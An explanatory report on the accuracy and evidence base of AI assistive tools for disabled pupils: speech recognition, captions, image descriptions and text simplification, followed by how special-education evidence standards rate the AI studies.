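Stuttering interrupts words in several ways, including blocks, stretched sounds and repeated sounds. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech-language pathologists, and concluded that research priorities and the usual tests are not based on what these people need. A study of spontaneous speech suggests that accuracy depends on the kind of hesitation. The recogniser in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech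 features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) got 93% of "uh" and "um" right, but only 30–56% of word-level interruptions and repetitions. It is therefore more useful to record which kinds of hesitation the software mishandles than to count how often a child hesitates.

Autistic children can face an additional gap in speech recognition accuracy. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports higher error rates for children who scored higher on a standard scale of autism-related behaviour, both among those under eight and among those over eight.

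When a speech recogniser gets a child's words wrong, the child may see or hear the mistake. But they can't catch it if they can't read the transcript, or if a reading app scores it without showing it to them. A recogniser can also correct errors the child did make. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) cites work showing that recognisers may replace a language learner's actual words with the correct form. If a child reads "house" as "horse" and the software changes it back to "house", the app praises the child for a misread word and the teacher doesn't find out about the error.

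Some developers build in this tidying on purpose. In DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* competition, the winners more than halved the error rate of the best existing model for children. One part of the competition scored models on the words a child meant to say, which suits dictation. It ignored mispronunciations, so "eye doh-noh" counted as "I don't know". The other part scored models on the exact sounds, as reading and speech assessments require. Schools need to know whether a product transcribes the intended words or the exact sounds.

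Lathouwers and colleagues found a cautious way to use speech recognition for reading practice. They accepted a child's reading as correct only when the transcript matched the printed text exactly. This rule accepted 42% of the clean recordings and 18% of the noisy ones, and a teacher could listen to the rest. At least 98.3% of the accepted readings were correct.

### Training on the right voices

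The Speech Accessibility Project collects and transcribes English speech from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke, so that developers can train speech recognisers on it. In its 2025 challenge, the winning team's model had a word error rate of 8.1% on speakers and sentences it had not seen before, compared with 17.8% for a baseline model that was not trained on the project's speech. But about three quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, which children hardly ever have.

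In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. They report character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words. The rate fell from 20% to 8.5% for nine new speakers with cerebral palsy, and from 15% to 7% for seven with Down syndrome. On new sentences, it fell most for the speakers who were hardest to recognise, from 52% to 31%, which still leaves nearly a third of the characters wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the remaining errors are tolerable in practice, and that such systems should support human communication partners, not replace them.

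Their results also show that a demonstration can make a system look more accurate than it is by using sentences from its training. For people the model had never heard, the error rate was 2.6% on sentences that had appeared in its training and 6.4% on new ones. Part of the gap arose because some of the familiar sentences were short commands, but among recordings of similar length the error rate was still 1.7 times as high on new sentences. A school should therefore make up its own test sentences, so that the system is unlikely to have been trained on them.

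Training on one person's voice can help even more. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, trained OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used public recogniser, on a few hundred recordings of himself. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, report that his word error rate on 100 new utterances fell from 30% to 12%. His phone app now recognises his speech and repeats it in a synthetic voice, and his recordings stay on his own machines. They estimate that others would need a few hours of labelled recordings and a couple of days of computing. Condado is an experienced programmer and could plan and correct the work himself. A child would need an adult to do that, would tire sooner and would have to record again as her voice changed.

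*Transforming Speech-Language Pathology with AI* describes a study of people with various speech disorders in which recognisers made more errors in conversation than on read speech, even after adapting to each speaker. The main reason was that sentences in conversation were longer and more complex.

### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can also transcribe sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority. Invented text was more common for people who paused for longer.

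At these rates, three of 300 clips would contain invented text, and in one of them the text would be harmful. These errors would barely change the word error rate. The finding also matters for children who need long pauses to plan or produce a word, because the model can insert invented text where the audio is nearly silent.

Later versions of Whisper still invent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40% of clips that contained no speech, often a subtitle-style phrase or a repeated acknowledgement. A modified version described in *CrisperWhisper* (2024) produced no harmful inventions on the recordings where the original had, but it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. When transcribing severely dysarthric speech, GPT-4o wrote fluent text in a language other than English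 for 38 of 284 sentences.

The newest version of a speech recognition model may not be the most accurate. When Zheng and colleagues compared untrained models on impaired speech, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 17.8% and its successor had an error rate of 22.8%. An automatic update could therefore make a tool worse for a disabled pupil while improving it for most customers.

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) reports some success in detecting invented text by examining the model's internal calculations. A school that uses a supplier's service has no access to those calculations. But it can test for invented text by running the tool for ten minutes in a room where nobody is talking, with the ventilation on and chairs scraping, and counting any words that appear as invented.

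### Guessing feelings from faces and voices

Some companies claim that their products can recognise emotions. The software measures features such as the shape of the mouth or the pitch of the voice, and assigns a label such as "happy", "angry" or "engaged", which it has learned from examples. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) cites work that includes databases of expressions taken from films and labels supplied by crowd workers. These labels record what strangers thought a face expressed, so software can score well by matching their judgements even if the person felt something else.

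That paper audits several models on children's faces and traces their shortcomings to the final stage, which turns visual features into a label, rather than to the features. Developers could retrain that stage on children's faces, but they would still lack reliable labels for autistic children. An autistic child may keep a still face when distressed, smile when anxious, look away in order to listen, or speak in a flat voice when content. People who don't know the child misread these signs, and software trained on their labels will repeat their mistakes. A child who has few words or finds feelings hard to name may not be able to supply the right label or object to a wrong one.

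A school has no right answers against which to check emotion recognition, so it cannot measure the error rate and has no basis for switching the feature on. The European Union also bans most emotion recognition in schools. Adults can ask a child how they feel, using pictures if necessary, and can learn from the family how the child shows distress.

### Captions in a lesson

Tomasz's biology teacher says 4,950 words in the lesson, speaking for 33 minutes at 150 words per minute. At a word error rate of 8%, Tomasz's captions contain 396 errors, or 12 a minute.

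If all 396 errors were omitted fillers such as "um" and "okay", Tomasz would miss nothing. But the captions could instead contain a single error. The teacher says "Do not put the stopper in while you heat the flask", and the caption omits "not". The word error rate is then 1 ÷ 4,950, or 0.02%, which is 396 times lower, yet Tomasz reads an instruction to heat a sealed flask. This kind of error is easy to make with everyday speech, since "can" and "can't" may differ by a barely audible consonant. Hearing pupils have the teacher's tone and emphasis to go on, while the caption gives Tomasz no sign that a word is missing.

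Researchers have tried to build better measures than word error rate. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two of these, ACE2 and NER. ACE2 uses a language model to weight each error by the importance of the word and how much the error changes the meaning. For NER, trained evaluators grade each error by severity and also count punctuation and speaker labels. The team asked 216 adults who regularly use captions, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate clips of live television.

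None of the three measures predicted the ratings of automatic captions well. Ignoring the sign, the correlation was 0.39 for word error rate, 0.38 for NER and 0.29 for ACE2. Even word error rate accounted for only about 15% of the variation in ratings (0.39 squared). It was also misleading as a way to compare automatic captions with the broadcasters' own, most of which were probably made by people. Automatic captions averaged 17% errors and the broadcasters' captions 34%, yet viewers gave the two almost the same marks when the timing was corrected. These viewers were adults, mostly confident in English, watching clips of no more than two minutes. A deaf 13-year-old who has to follow a whole lesson and learn new vocabulary from it may well find the same captions harder.

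Delay clearly lowered viewers' ratings of captions. Automatic captions scored 5.20 out of 7 when they appeared on time and 4.81 when they were two seconds late. Broadcast captions fell from 5.09 to 3.66 with their original delay, typically seven to 12 seconds. At 150 words per minute, a two-second delay puts captions five words behind the speaker, and an eight-second delay puts them 20 words behind. When the teacher points at a diagram and says "this one carries blood back to the heart", Tomasz reads the sentence after her hand has moved on. When she asks a question, somebody else answers before he finishes reading it. Hard-of-hearing viewers, who were more likely to have the sound on, marked delayed captions down more heavily than deaf viewers did.

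Live captioning no longer requires long delays. The live systems that Nguyen and colleagues entered in the 2026 challenge ran on ordinary processors and were nearly as accurate as their offline systems. They showed a first stable word after about 0.4 seconds and the final text about half a second after the speaker stopped. A school's network and display can add to the delay, so staff should time the captions in the actual classroom.

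Word error rate does not count missing speaker labels, which can also mislead readers. Suppose a classmate says "The heart has three chambers" and the teacher replies "Not quite." Without labels, a deaf pupil reading the captions may think the teacher said the first sentence. Overlapping talk and background noise also raise error rates, so captions are usually least accurate during group work, when a deaf pupil most needs to know who is speaking.

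A person can correct automatic captions during a lesson. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) proposes sharing that work among several people and cites studies showing that automatic captions alone do not give deaf readers full access.

Some suppliers offer signing avatars, animated figures that translate speech or text into a sign language. These don't help deaf pupils who don't sign. Sign languages have their own grammar, which relies heavily on facial expression and the use of space. In American Sign Language, for example, a headshake can make a sentence negative and raised eyebrows can turn it into a question. An avatar with accurate hands but a stiff face can lose a "not" as easily as a caption can. It will also sign a mistranslated sentence as smoothly as a correct one. A teacher who doesn't sign cannot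 notice either fault, and a pupil who relies on the avatar has nothing to compare it with. A fluent deaf signer should judge the output, and an avatar should not replace an interpreter when a pupil needs to ask questions.

### Pictures, diagrams and graphs

Aisha, another invented pupil, is 15 and blind. Her phone describes images using a model trained on pictures paired with text. Like a language model, it produces a likely description, and it can add things that are usually found in such a scene. It describes one photograph of a pupil at a laboratory bench as "a student wearing safety goggles", although the student has none.

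An invented detail may do less harm in a description of a holiday photograph than in one of a diagram, where one small relationship can be the whole point. Arrows in a food web run from the food to the animal that eats it, so a learner whose description reverses the arrow between a rabbit and a fox would be led to believe that the rabbit eats the fox. Graphs are harder to describe because the scale has to be right as well as the shapes. For example, if a bar chart shows that two schools recycled 52 and 56 tonnes, and its axis starts at 50, the second bar is three times as tall as the first. A description based on the heights would lead the learner to believe that the second school recycled three times as much, when it recycled about 8% more.

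Even a good image description can give away the answer to a test question, such as when a student has to find the trend in a graph and the description reads "sales rise until 2019 and then fall". The teacher has to decide before the test whether the description should give the student the data or an interpretation of it.

Blind people often check an image description by asking a sighted person, comparing several apps or retaking the picture, though retaking it still misses many mistakes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* tested a tool that gathers several descriptions of one image and shows where they differ. The 15 blind and low-vision participants spotted far more unreliable claims with the tool than with a single description. Agreement between descriptions is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because models with similar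 training can make the same mistake.

The wording of a question can also affect the model's answer. "What colour are her goggles?" assumes the student is wearing goggles, so the model may name a colour even if she isn't. "What is on the student's face?" allows the answer "nothing". Pupils can practise asking open questions like this about pictures whose contents they already know.

A teacher can test an image description tool on Aisha's own textbooks by writing five questions about each of ten diagrams and graphs, including some about things the image does not show. One colleague answers from the image, and another, who has not seen it, answers from the description alone. The description has failed if their answers differ. Aisha should also get the table of numbers for each graph and, for any diagram she must know in detail, a raised version she can feel.

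### Simplified text

A text simplifier is usually a language model that rewrites a passage with shorter sentences and more common words. It is most likely to lose conditions, exceptions and degrees of certainty, because these make sentences long.

Consider a school rule: "You may leave the building if a teacher is with you." A simplifier might produce "You may leave the building." The Flesch-Kincaid formula, a common measure of readability, estimates a US school grade from the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word:

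grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The original rule has 11 words and 13 syllables, which gives it a grade of 2.6. The shortened rule has five words and six syllables, which gives it a grade of 0.5. The simplifier therefore scores better on this formula when it removes the condition that keeps the child safe.

Simplification tools can also change the meaning of a text in less obvious ways. For example, a tool can rewrite "Some historians think that food exports made the famine worse" as "Food exports caused the famine". The new sentence presents a disputed claim as fact and a contributing factor as the only cause. A pupil who learns it may get an exam question wrong, and the teacher may conclude that the pupil did not understand the lesson.

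Pupils who need simplified text because the original is too hard are the least able to check the simplified version against the original. Their needs differ. Kieran has trouble reading words but follows complex ideas when he hears them. Software that reads the original aloud gives him all of its content and lets him check a simplified version if he uses one. A pupil with an intellectual disability may need help with the ideas themselves, such as shorter steps, pictures or an example from daily life. Giving both pupils the same simplified page would be convenient for the teacher but would suit neither pupil very well.

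Simplification can also lower adults' expectations of a pupil. If Kieran reads only simplified history for a year, he never meets words like "exports" or "disputed", and his teacher can't find out whether he could have coped with them. Staff should keep the original text available, mark the words the pupil needs to learn so that the software leaves them in, and regularly offer a harder version, since the pupil may be able to read more than they expect.

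To check a passage, a teacher can underline every number and every "not", "unless", "only", "some" and "before" in the original, then look for each one in the simplified version. This takes a few minutes and finds many of the dangerous changes. The teacher can find others by asking the pupil what he would do in a particular case. For the rule about leaving the building, the teacher might ask, "Your teacher has gone to lunch. Can you go out?"

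### A local test

Published error rates help a school decide which tools to try, but they cannot show how a tool will perform for a particular pupil in their own classrooms, so the school has to measure that itself. The procedure below uses captions as its main example but works for the other tools with small changes.

1. **Sample the pupil's real settings.** For captions, record a teacher at the front, a class discussion and a practical lesson, with at least 500 words of speech from each. For recognition of the pupil's own speech, collect about 100 utterances, including conversation and one-word messages, some when she is rested and some when she is tired.
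2. **Write down what people really said.** Whoever does this should know the speaker and should not have seen the AI's transcript, which would influence what they hear.
3. **Add some difficult sentences.** Have the teacher say 60 instructions containing negatives, numbers or conditions. Even if the tool gets all 60 right, its true error rate on such sentences could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
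4. **Grade each error by its consequence.** Two people should do this separately and discuss any differences, and the pupil should help where possible.

| Grade | What the error does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The meaning survives | A lost "um" |
| Confusing | The learner can tell that something is wrong | "The cell has a new clear us" |
| Misleading | The output makes sense and is wrong | "Mitosis" for "meiosis" |
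| Dangerous | Acting on it could injure someone or lead adults to a serious wrong decision | A lost "not" in a safety instruction |

The school should report the number of errors in each grade and not combine them into a score, because the grades are only ranks. Tomasz's results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Setting | Words | Errors | Word error rate | Misleading | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
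| Teacher at the front | 3,000 | 120 | 4% | 6 | 0 |
| Class discussion | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 21 | 0 |
| Practical lesson | 500 | 60 | 12% | 9 | 2 |
| All | 4,500 | 360 | 8% | 36 | 2 |

The overall error rate of 8% does not match the rate in any of the three settings. Discussions have the highest error rate, but the practical lesson is the most urgent problem because the captions contain a dangerous error every 250 words, or every 100 seconds at 150 words per minute. On these figures, Tomasz could use the captions when the teacher is at the front and key terms are on the board. In practicals, he would need written safety instructions and a person beside him.

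A school that tests several pupils should report each pupil's results and point out the worst, without identifying the pupils outside the team. More recordings of the same few pupils do not make up for testing so few. Nguyen and colleagues found that many apparent improvements on their panel of 41 speakers were smaller than the differences between speakers, and that these improvements rarely recurred with other speakers. They also found that some changes that did not affect the average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

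Finally, the plan should include a named person who takes over when the tool fails, and a way for the pupil to call on them. For Tomasz, this might be an assistant who types corrections into the captions and takes notes if they stop. For a child with dysarthria, it should be someone who already understands her speech. When Condado was a student, his lecturer Fernando Lobo could not follow the questions he asked in class, so a classmate who was used to his voice repeated them. After a while, Lobo understood him without help.

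## Judging the published evidence that a tool helps

A reading app can recognise every word a pupil says without teaching the pupil anything. To find out whether a tool helps, schools would need to compare pupils' progress with what it would have been without the tool. Few can do that before they buy, so they rely on published studies, often ones the supplier has picked. Special education has standards for judging such studies, and so far the research on AI does poorly against them.

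### The Council for Exceptional Children's standards

Special education has its own rules for judging evidence, the *Standards for Evidence-Based Practices in Special Education* (2014) of the Council for Exceptional Children (CEC), an international association of special educators. Seven researchers wrote the standards for the council, and 23 others commented anonymously. Cook, Buysse and colleagues (2015) report in *CEC's standards for classifying the evidence base of practices in special education* that raters who applied the standards in a pilot agreed adequately with one another.

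The Council for Exceptional Children (CEC) counts only two kinds of study as evidence that a tool helps. In a group comparison, some pupils use the tool and others do not, and the researchers either assign pupils at random or otherwise make sure that the groups are comparable. In a single-case design, the researchers compare each of a few learners' results across planned conditions, such as with and without the tool. Measuring pupils once before and once after they use a tool doesn't count, because they might have improved anyway.

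A study must also meet every quality indicator that applies to its design, which is 24 of the 28 for group comparisons and 22 for single-case designs. Researchers must describe the pupils and their disabilities, check that people used the tool as intended, and report every outcome measure, including any that did not improve. Two of the indicators are hard to meet in studies of AI tools. Researchers must describe the tool well enough for others to repeat the study, but a product's name does not identify the model behind it. Pupils in the comparison group must also have little or no access to the tool, which is difficult to arrange for a chatbot when 73% of the disabled pupils in Laird and colleagues' survey already used one.

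Reviewers then count the sound studies and put the practice in one of five classes.

| Class | Positive studies required | Limits on other results |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based | 2 randomised comparisons with at least 60 participants in total, or 4 non-randomised with at least 120, or 5 single-case studies with at least 20 | No negative studies; at least 3 positive studies for each neutral or mixed one |
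| Potentially evidence-based | 1 randomised comparison, or 2–3 non-randomised, or 2–4 single-case studies | No negative studies; at least 2 positive studies for each neutral or mixed one |
| Mixed evidence | Enough for either class above | Fewer than 2 positive studies for each neutral or mixed one, or some negative studies, but no more than there are positive ones |
| Insufficient evidence | Too few for any other class | |
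| Negative effects | None | At least 2 negative studies, and more negative than positive |

A practice can also reach the top two classes by meeting half the requirements for each of two designs. One randomised trial with 30 pupils and three single-case studies with ten pupils in total would qualify a practice as "evidence-based".

A single-case study is positive if at least three quarters of its cases show a meaningful improvement and none gets worse, with a minimum of three cases. For group comparisons, reviewers choose a threshold in advance for the effect size (*d* or *g*). This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the effect size is 0.25, the average pupil who used the tool scores higher than about 60% of those who did not.

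Each classification covers one practice, one outcome and one group of learners. Reviewers could classify the effect of a particular kind of word prediction on the spelling of children with dyslexia, for example, but "AI for disabled pupils" is too broad to classify.

### Clearinghouse ratings and ESSA tiers

The What Works Clearinghouse, part of the US Education Department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), rates individual studies. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the ratings. A randomised trial "meets standards without reservations" if few pupils drop out and dropout is similar in both groups. A trial with uneven dropout meets them "with reservations". Dropout matters because when the pupils who struggle most give up on an app, the average score of those who remain goes up even if nobody has learned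 anything. A non-randomised study can get only the second rating, and only if the groups' average scores beforehand differ by no more than 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.25 if the researchers adjust for the difference.

These ratings describe a study's design. A trial that finds an app useless can still meet the standards without reservations, so a brochure that quotes the rating should also give the result.

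The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal law on US schools, sorts evidence into four tiers. "Strong" evidence requires at least one well-run experiment that found a statistically significant benefit. "Moderate" evidence requires a similar result from a quasi-experiment, which compares groups without random assignment, and "promising" evidence requires a similar result from a correlational study with statistical controls. For the fourth tier, a product needs only a research-based rationale and continuing efforts to study its effects. In 2016 guidance, the Education Department added that strong and moderate evidence should come from at least 350 pupils at more than one site.

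The three systems can lead to quite different conclusions about the same evidence. The cases below are invented, and all the studies in them are well run.

| Evidence for a tool | CEC | Clearinghouse | ESSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomised trial with 40 pupils and a clear benefit | Potentially evidence-based | Meets standards without reservations | Strong under the law, but promising at most under the guidance |
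| Five positive single-case studies with 20 pupils in total | Evidence-based | Rates each study under separate rules | Too few pupils for the top two tiers under the guidance |
| One correlational study of 5,000 pupils | Does not count | Does not meet standards | Promising |
| A rationale and a plan to study the effects | Insufficient evidence | Nothing to rate | Fourth tier |

A supplier can therefore truthfully say that its product has "ESSA evidence" even if nobody has tested it. For a decision about a disabled pupil, CEC's classes are the most useful of the three because they depend on who took part in the studies. They are also fairly lenient, since two trials with 30 pupils each can put a practice in the top class.

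### Why trials with rare disabilities stay small

Smaller effects require larger trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d*, a trial needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² pupils per group. For an effect of 0.27, which is typical of good tutoring software, that makes about 215 pupils per group, or 430 in all. If one pupil in 2,000 has Nell's combination of movement and speech difficulties, researchers would have to recruit every such child among 860,000 pupils, or from 18 school districts with 50,000 pupils each.

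*Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences* (2026), the institute's report on its own future, lists further obstacles: needs vary widely even among pupils with the same diagnosis, it can be unethical to deny a service to a comparison group, and outcomes such as progress towards IEP goals are less standardised than state test scores. Recruiting pupils with many different disabilities would fill a trial faster, but the average result could hide that the tool helped some and held others back. CEC's acceptance of single-case designs is a sensible response, because 20 children like Nell are much easier to find than 430.

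### Eleven papers, all of them positive

Paglialunga and Melogno (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities*, reviewed experiments published since 2022 on learners with dyslexia and similar difficulties. They found 11 papers reporting 10 independent experiments with 3,033 participants. Every paper reported a benefit, but none had a low risk of bias.

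The review rates seven papers at moderate risk (70%), three at high risk (30%) and one at serious risk (10%), which adds up to 110%. The total is wrong because the review counts papers but divides by the number of experiments, which is ten. Two of the moderate-risk papers describe the same experiment. Counting it once gives six experiments at moderate risk, three at high risk and one at serious risk. This means 40% of the experiments were at high or serious risk, so the 30% in the review's abstract is too low.

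The number of participants is also misleading. It includes 1,237 university students who answered a questionnaire, 20 datasets that one team used to compare AI programs, and 760 Swedish pupils without maths difficulties. Without these and a few others who had no learning disability, at most 985 learners with a learning disability took part in a test of a tool, and many of them were in comparison groups.

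Three of the experiments had no comparison group and only measured pupils before and after they used the tool, a design that CEC does not count. A study of Speechify, an app that reads text aloud, shows how much a comparison can matter. Dyslexic pupils in Nigeria gained 15.2 points in reading over three weeks with the app, while others gained 10.2 points through collaborative learning. The app's advantage over collaborative learning was about five points, a third of the gain measured in the pupils who used it.

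In the largest experiment, 1,006 Swedish eight-year-olds received one of four kinds of arithmetic teaching. Across all pupils, practice chosen by AI worked best, with an effect of 0.80. But among the 246 pupils with maths difficulties, memorisation had a larger effect than practice chosen by AI (1.94 against 1.63). The review's abstract lists the 1.63 among its strongest results but does not mention that memorisation, which used no AI, had a larger effect.

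ChatGPT was tested in two experiments, one on reading and one on maths, and every other tool in only one. CEC classifies each outcome separately, so ChatGPT's two experiments can't be combined. With one experiment per outcome, no tool could be classed higher than "potentially evidence-based", and even that requires a randomised trial that met all 24 indicators. The Swedish experiment and the study of ChatGPT for reading are the best candidates, but the review lists them as randomised in one table and quasi-experimental in two others. If they were not randomised, CEC would class the evidence for both tools as insufficient.

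### The effect of −1.66

The review's most striking number comes from the ChatGPT reading study by Gharaibeh and Basulayyim, which involved 60 Arabic-speaking children with dyslexia, aged eight to 11, in the United Arab Emirates. All the children had standard teaching, and half also had reading sessions with ChatGPT that included personalised comprehension exercises and immediate feedback. The review gives the effect on reading comprehension as *d* = −1.66 and calls it a very large benefit.

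The minus sign almost certainly comes from the order of subtraction. Suppose the ChatGPT group averaged 70 marks and the other group 53.4, with a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting the other group's average from the ChatGPT group's gives an effect of 1.66, and reversing the order gives −1.66. According to the review, the ChatGPT group did better, and the review's results table shows the same effect without the minus sign. Anyone who copied the negative figure into a meta-analysis, which pools results from several studies, would record a large benefit as a large harm.

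An effect of 1.66 means the average child who used ChatGPT scored higher than about 95% of the comparison group. With 60 children, the margin of error runs from roughly 1.1 to 2.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another strength is that the assessors did not know which group each child was in. But the ChatGPT group received something extra, and the comparison group did not get an equivalent amount of reading practice with a teacher or a worksheet, so the result cannot show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot. A school should also ask who wrote the comprehension test and whether the children took it without ChatGPT.

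### Robots and older software

*AI-based educational interventions for enhancing cognitive learning processes in students with disabilities* (2026), a meta-analysis from East China Normal University, reports a larger average effect, 0.726. It combines 42 effect sizes from 20 studies published between 2010 and 2025. At that size, the average pupil who used AI would do better than about 77% of those who did not.

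The outcomes were attention (0.817), memory (0.783) and the management of cognitive load (0.691), the demand a task makes on working memory. These matter for learning, but a pupil can pay closer attention to a screen without reading better. None of the three outcomes shows whether a sentence expressed what a child meant.

The technologies also varied, and studies of robots tended to find larger effects. A robot may hold an autistic child's attention because it moves or behaves predictably, but a language model on a tablet does not move and is less predictable. Much of the period also came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The average is reasonable evidence that some computer-based teaching can engage disabled pupils, but it provides very little evidence about a tool that drafts Nell's sentences or rewrites Kieran's paragraphs.

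Other reviews do not fill the gap. *A systematic review of the effects of AI on the educational performance* (Pittas and Nussbaumer, 2025) found 15 papers on children with neurodevelopmental disabilities, most of them limited to particular disabilities, technologies or groups.

### What better trials of tutoring software found

Leite and colleagues set a stricter standard in their meta-analysis of intelligent tutoring systems, programs that model what each pupil knows and adapt every step to it. Out of 2,218 studies, they kept 18, all randomised trials in US schools. The average effect size was 0.271, which would put the average pupil who used a tutor ahead of about 61% of those who did not. This benefit is worthwhile but far smaller than the effects in the reviews of disabled learners. The search ended in 2021, so the tutors predate current language models. One reading program supplied half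 of the 77 effect sizes.

| Subgroup | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Studies of low achievers | 0.270 |
| Studies of pupils in general | 0.216 |
| Tests made by the researchers | 0.483 |
| Standardised tests | 0.200 |
| Tested immediately afterwards | 0.460 |
| Tested at the end of the school year | 0.155 |
| Used for more than six months | 0.110 |

The result for low achievers is encouraging, but an earlier meta-analysis of maths tutors found a slightly negative effect for this group (−0.18). Leite and colleagues report no separate result for disabled pupils. Results for low achievers are a poor substitute, because a tutor that helps sighted pupils who are failing may be unusable for a blind pupil, even one with excellent marks.

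Leite and colleagues' estimate for researcher-made tests is very uncertain, but there is good reason to expect larger effects on such tests. Suppose Kieran's spelling app drills 40 words and he learns 20 of them. His score on the supplier's test of those 40 words rises by 50 percentage points. A general test of 50 words, drawn from the 2,000 most common, would include about one drilled word, which he has an even chance of having learned, so his score would rise by about one percentage point on average. Both results are accurate, but the general test is a much better measure of his overall spelling.

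For this reason, CEC suggests that reviewers might raise the threshold for a positive effect from 0.25 to 0.40 when researchers evaluate a teaching technique with their own tests. By those thresholds, the average effect of the tutors would count as positive on researchers' tests and neutral on standardised ones.

Standardised tests are not always better for disabled pupils. Nell cannot take a test that requires her to read aloud, and a test designed for her whole age group may miss progress that matters a great deal to her. The best compromise is a custom test written by someone other than the supplier, with items the tool has not taught.

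### Missing studies and changing products

Publication bias arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published than others, and small studies make it worse. Suppose a tutor's true effect is 0.27, and many teams each test it on 30 pupils, 15 in each group. With so few pupils, a measured effect must be at least about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Roughly one team in ten would measure an effect that large. If journals published only those results, the average published effect would be about 0.9, more than three times the true effect.

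Paglialunga and Melogno suspect publication bias in their own review because every result was positive. Even if all ten tools worked and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the chance of ten positive results would be only 11%. Weak designs may explain part of the pattern, since a before-and-after comparison of scores is likely to show improvement whether or not the tool helps. Ten experiments this different are too few for a common check for missing studies, which plots each study's effect against its size.

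In the tutoring trials, effects from theses, which often never reach a journal, averaged 0.625, while those from journal articles averaged 0.190. Publication bias would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, but only seven effects came from theses, so the difference could easily be chance.

A published study may also describe a product that no longer exists. The children in the ChatGPT reading study used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. A trial that lasts a school year may take another year to appear in a journal, and the Clearinghouse's fuller reviews have taken up to three years. A newer model might well do better, but updates can make a tool worse for disabled users, as happened with one version of the Whisper speech recogniser.

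Evidence about a teaching method stays useful longer than evidence about one version of a product. In the tutoring trials, the strongest predictor of a program's effect was whether it provided worked examples, and a new model can still provide them. A school can rely on older trials to judge the method, as long as it tests the current version's accuracy itself. It should ask the supplier which version the researchers studied, what has changed since, and whether the supplier has run any unpublished studies.

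### Using a tool before the trials exist

Nell is six. If her IEP team waited for a good two-year trial that started today and took a year to publish, she would be nine before anyone saw the results. There may never be a large trial for a rare combination of disabilities. The team has to consider assistive technology every year regardless, and if it refused every unproven tool, she would keep whatever she has now, which may be no better tested.

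This objection is strongest for tools that provide access. Nobody needs a randomised trial to show that Aisha, who is blind, gets more from a page when software reads it aloud. Her school needs to know whether the software reads it correctly, and a local test can answer that. Claims about learning are different because a pupil's progress has many causes. If a supplier says that its tutor will improve Kieran's reading, a demonstration in which he enjoys using it and gets the answers right is weak evidence.

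Using an ineffective tool can also harm learners. Ten minutes a day spent on an AI arithmetic program can't be spent on the memorisation practice that worked better for the Swedish pupils with maths difficulties. Facilitated communication spread and did severe harm, although a message-passing test could have shown in an afternoon that it didn't work.

Schools can therefore reasonably allow a promising tool on trial when its mistakes would do little harm and staff can easily withdraw it. The school should decide beforehand what improvement it expects, how to measure it and when to stop if there is none. A single-case experiment can then provide evidence about the individual pupil. Paglialunga and Melogno similarly support publicly funded pilots but consider widespread compulsory adoption premature.

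### Who produces the evidence in the United States

IES has long been the main federal source of such studies. *Rebuilding IES to amplify the impact of education research on student outcomes* (Bassok, Jackson and Kurlaender, 2026) reports that the government cancelled roughly $1 billion of education research funding in February 2025 and then laid off most of the institute's staff. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General found that the most valuable contracts the department terminated were for education studies, some of which the law appears to require.

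The president proposed cutting the budget of the Institute of Education Sciences by two thirds, but Congress cut only $28 million from its $793 million, according to *Will the Ed. Dept. Act on Recommendations to Overhaul Its Research Arm?* (Sawchuk and Stone, 2026). The part of the institute that matters most here, the National Center for Special Education Research, has typically had $55–65 million a year, or between $7 and $9 for each pupil in special education.

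The report on the institute's future, published in February 2026, warns that AI tools for disabled people are flooding the market with little quality control. One developer told the report's author that schools wanted to buy a reading tool that was not ready. The report suggests that a federal research centre could work out how to evaluate AI products. But it also recommends that the special education centre shift some of its effort from interventions to policy, and that the Clearinghouse stop reviewing individual studies and products and concentrate on guides for teachers. The guides are popular and the reviews were slow, but if the department follows this advice, schools will be less likely to find an official rating for a new AI tool.

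The education secretary did not commit to the recommendations. The American Educational Research Association's *Reimagining IES Report Offers Recommendations for “Relevance and Renewal”* notes that the cuts had disrupted work that already followed several of the recommendations. Nathan Jones, the head of the special education centre, left on 1 July. His farewell letter, *From the NCSER Commissioner* (Jones, 2026), describes expanded staff workloads, but also an AI institute, funded jointly with the National Science Foundation, that is developing tools for pupils with speech and language needs.

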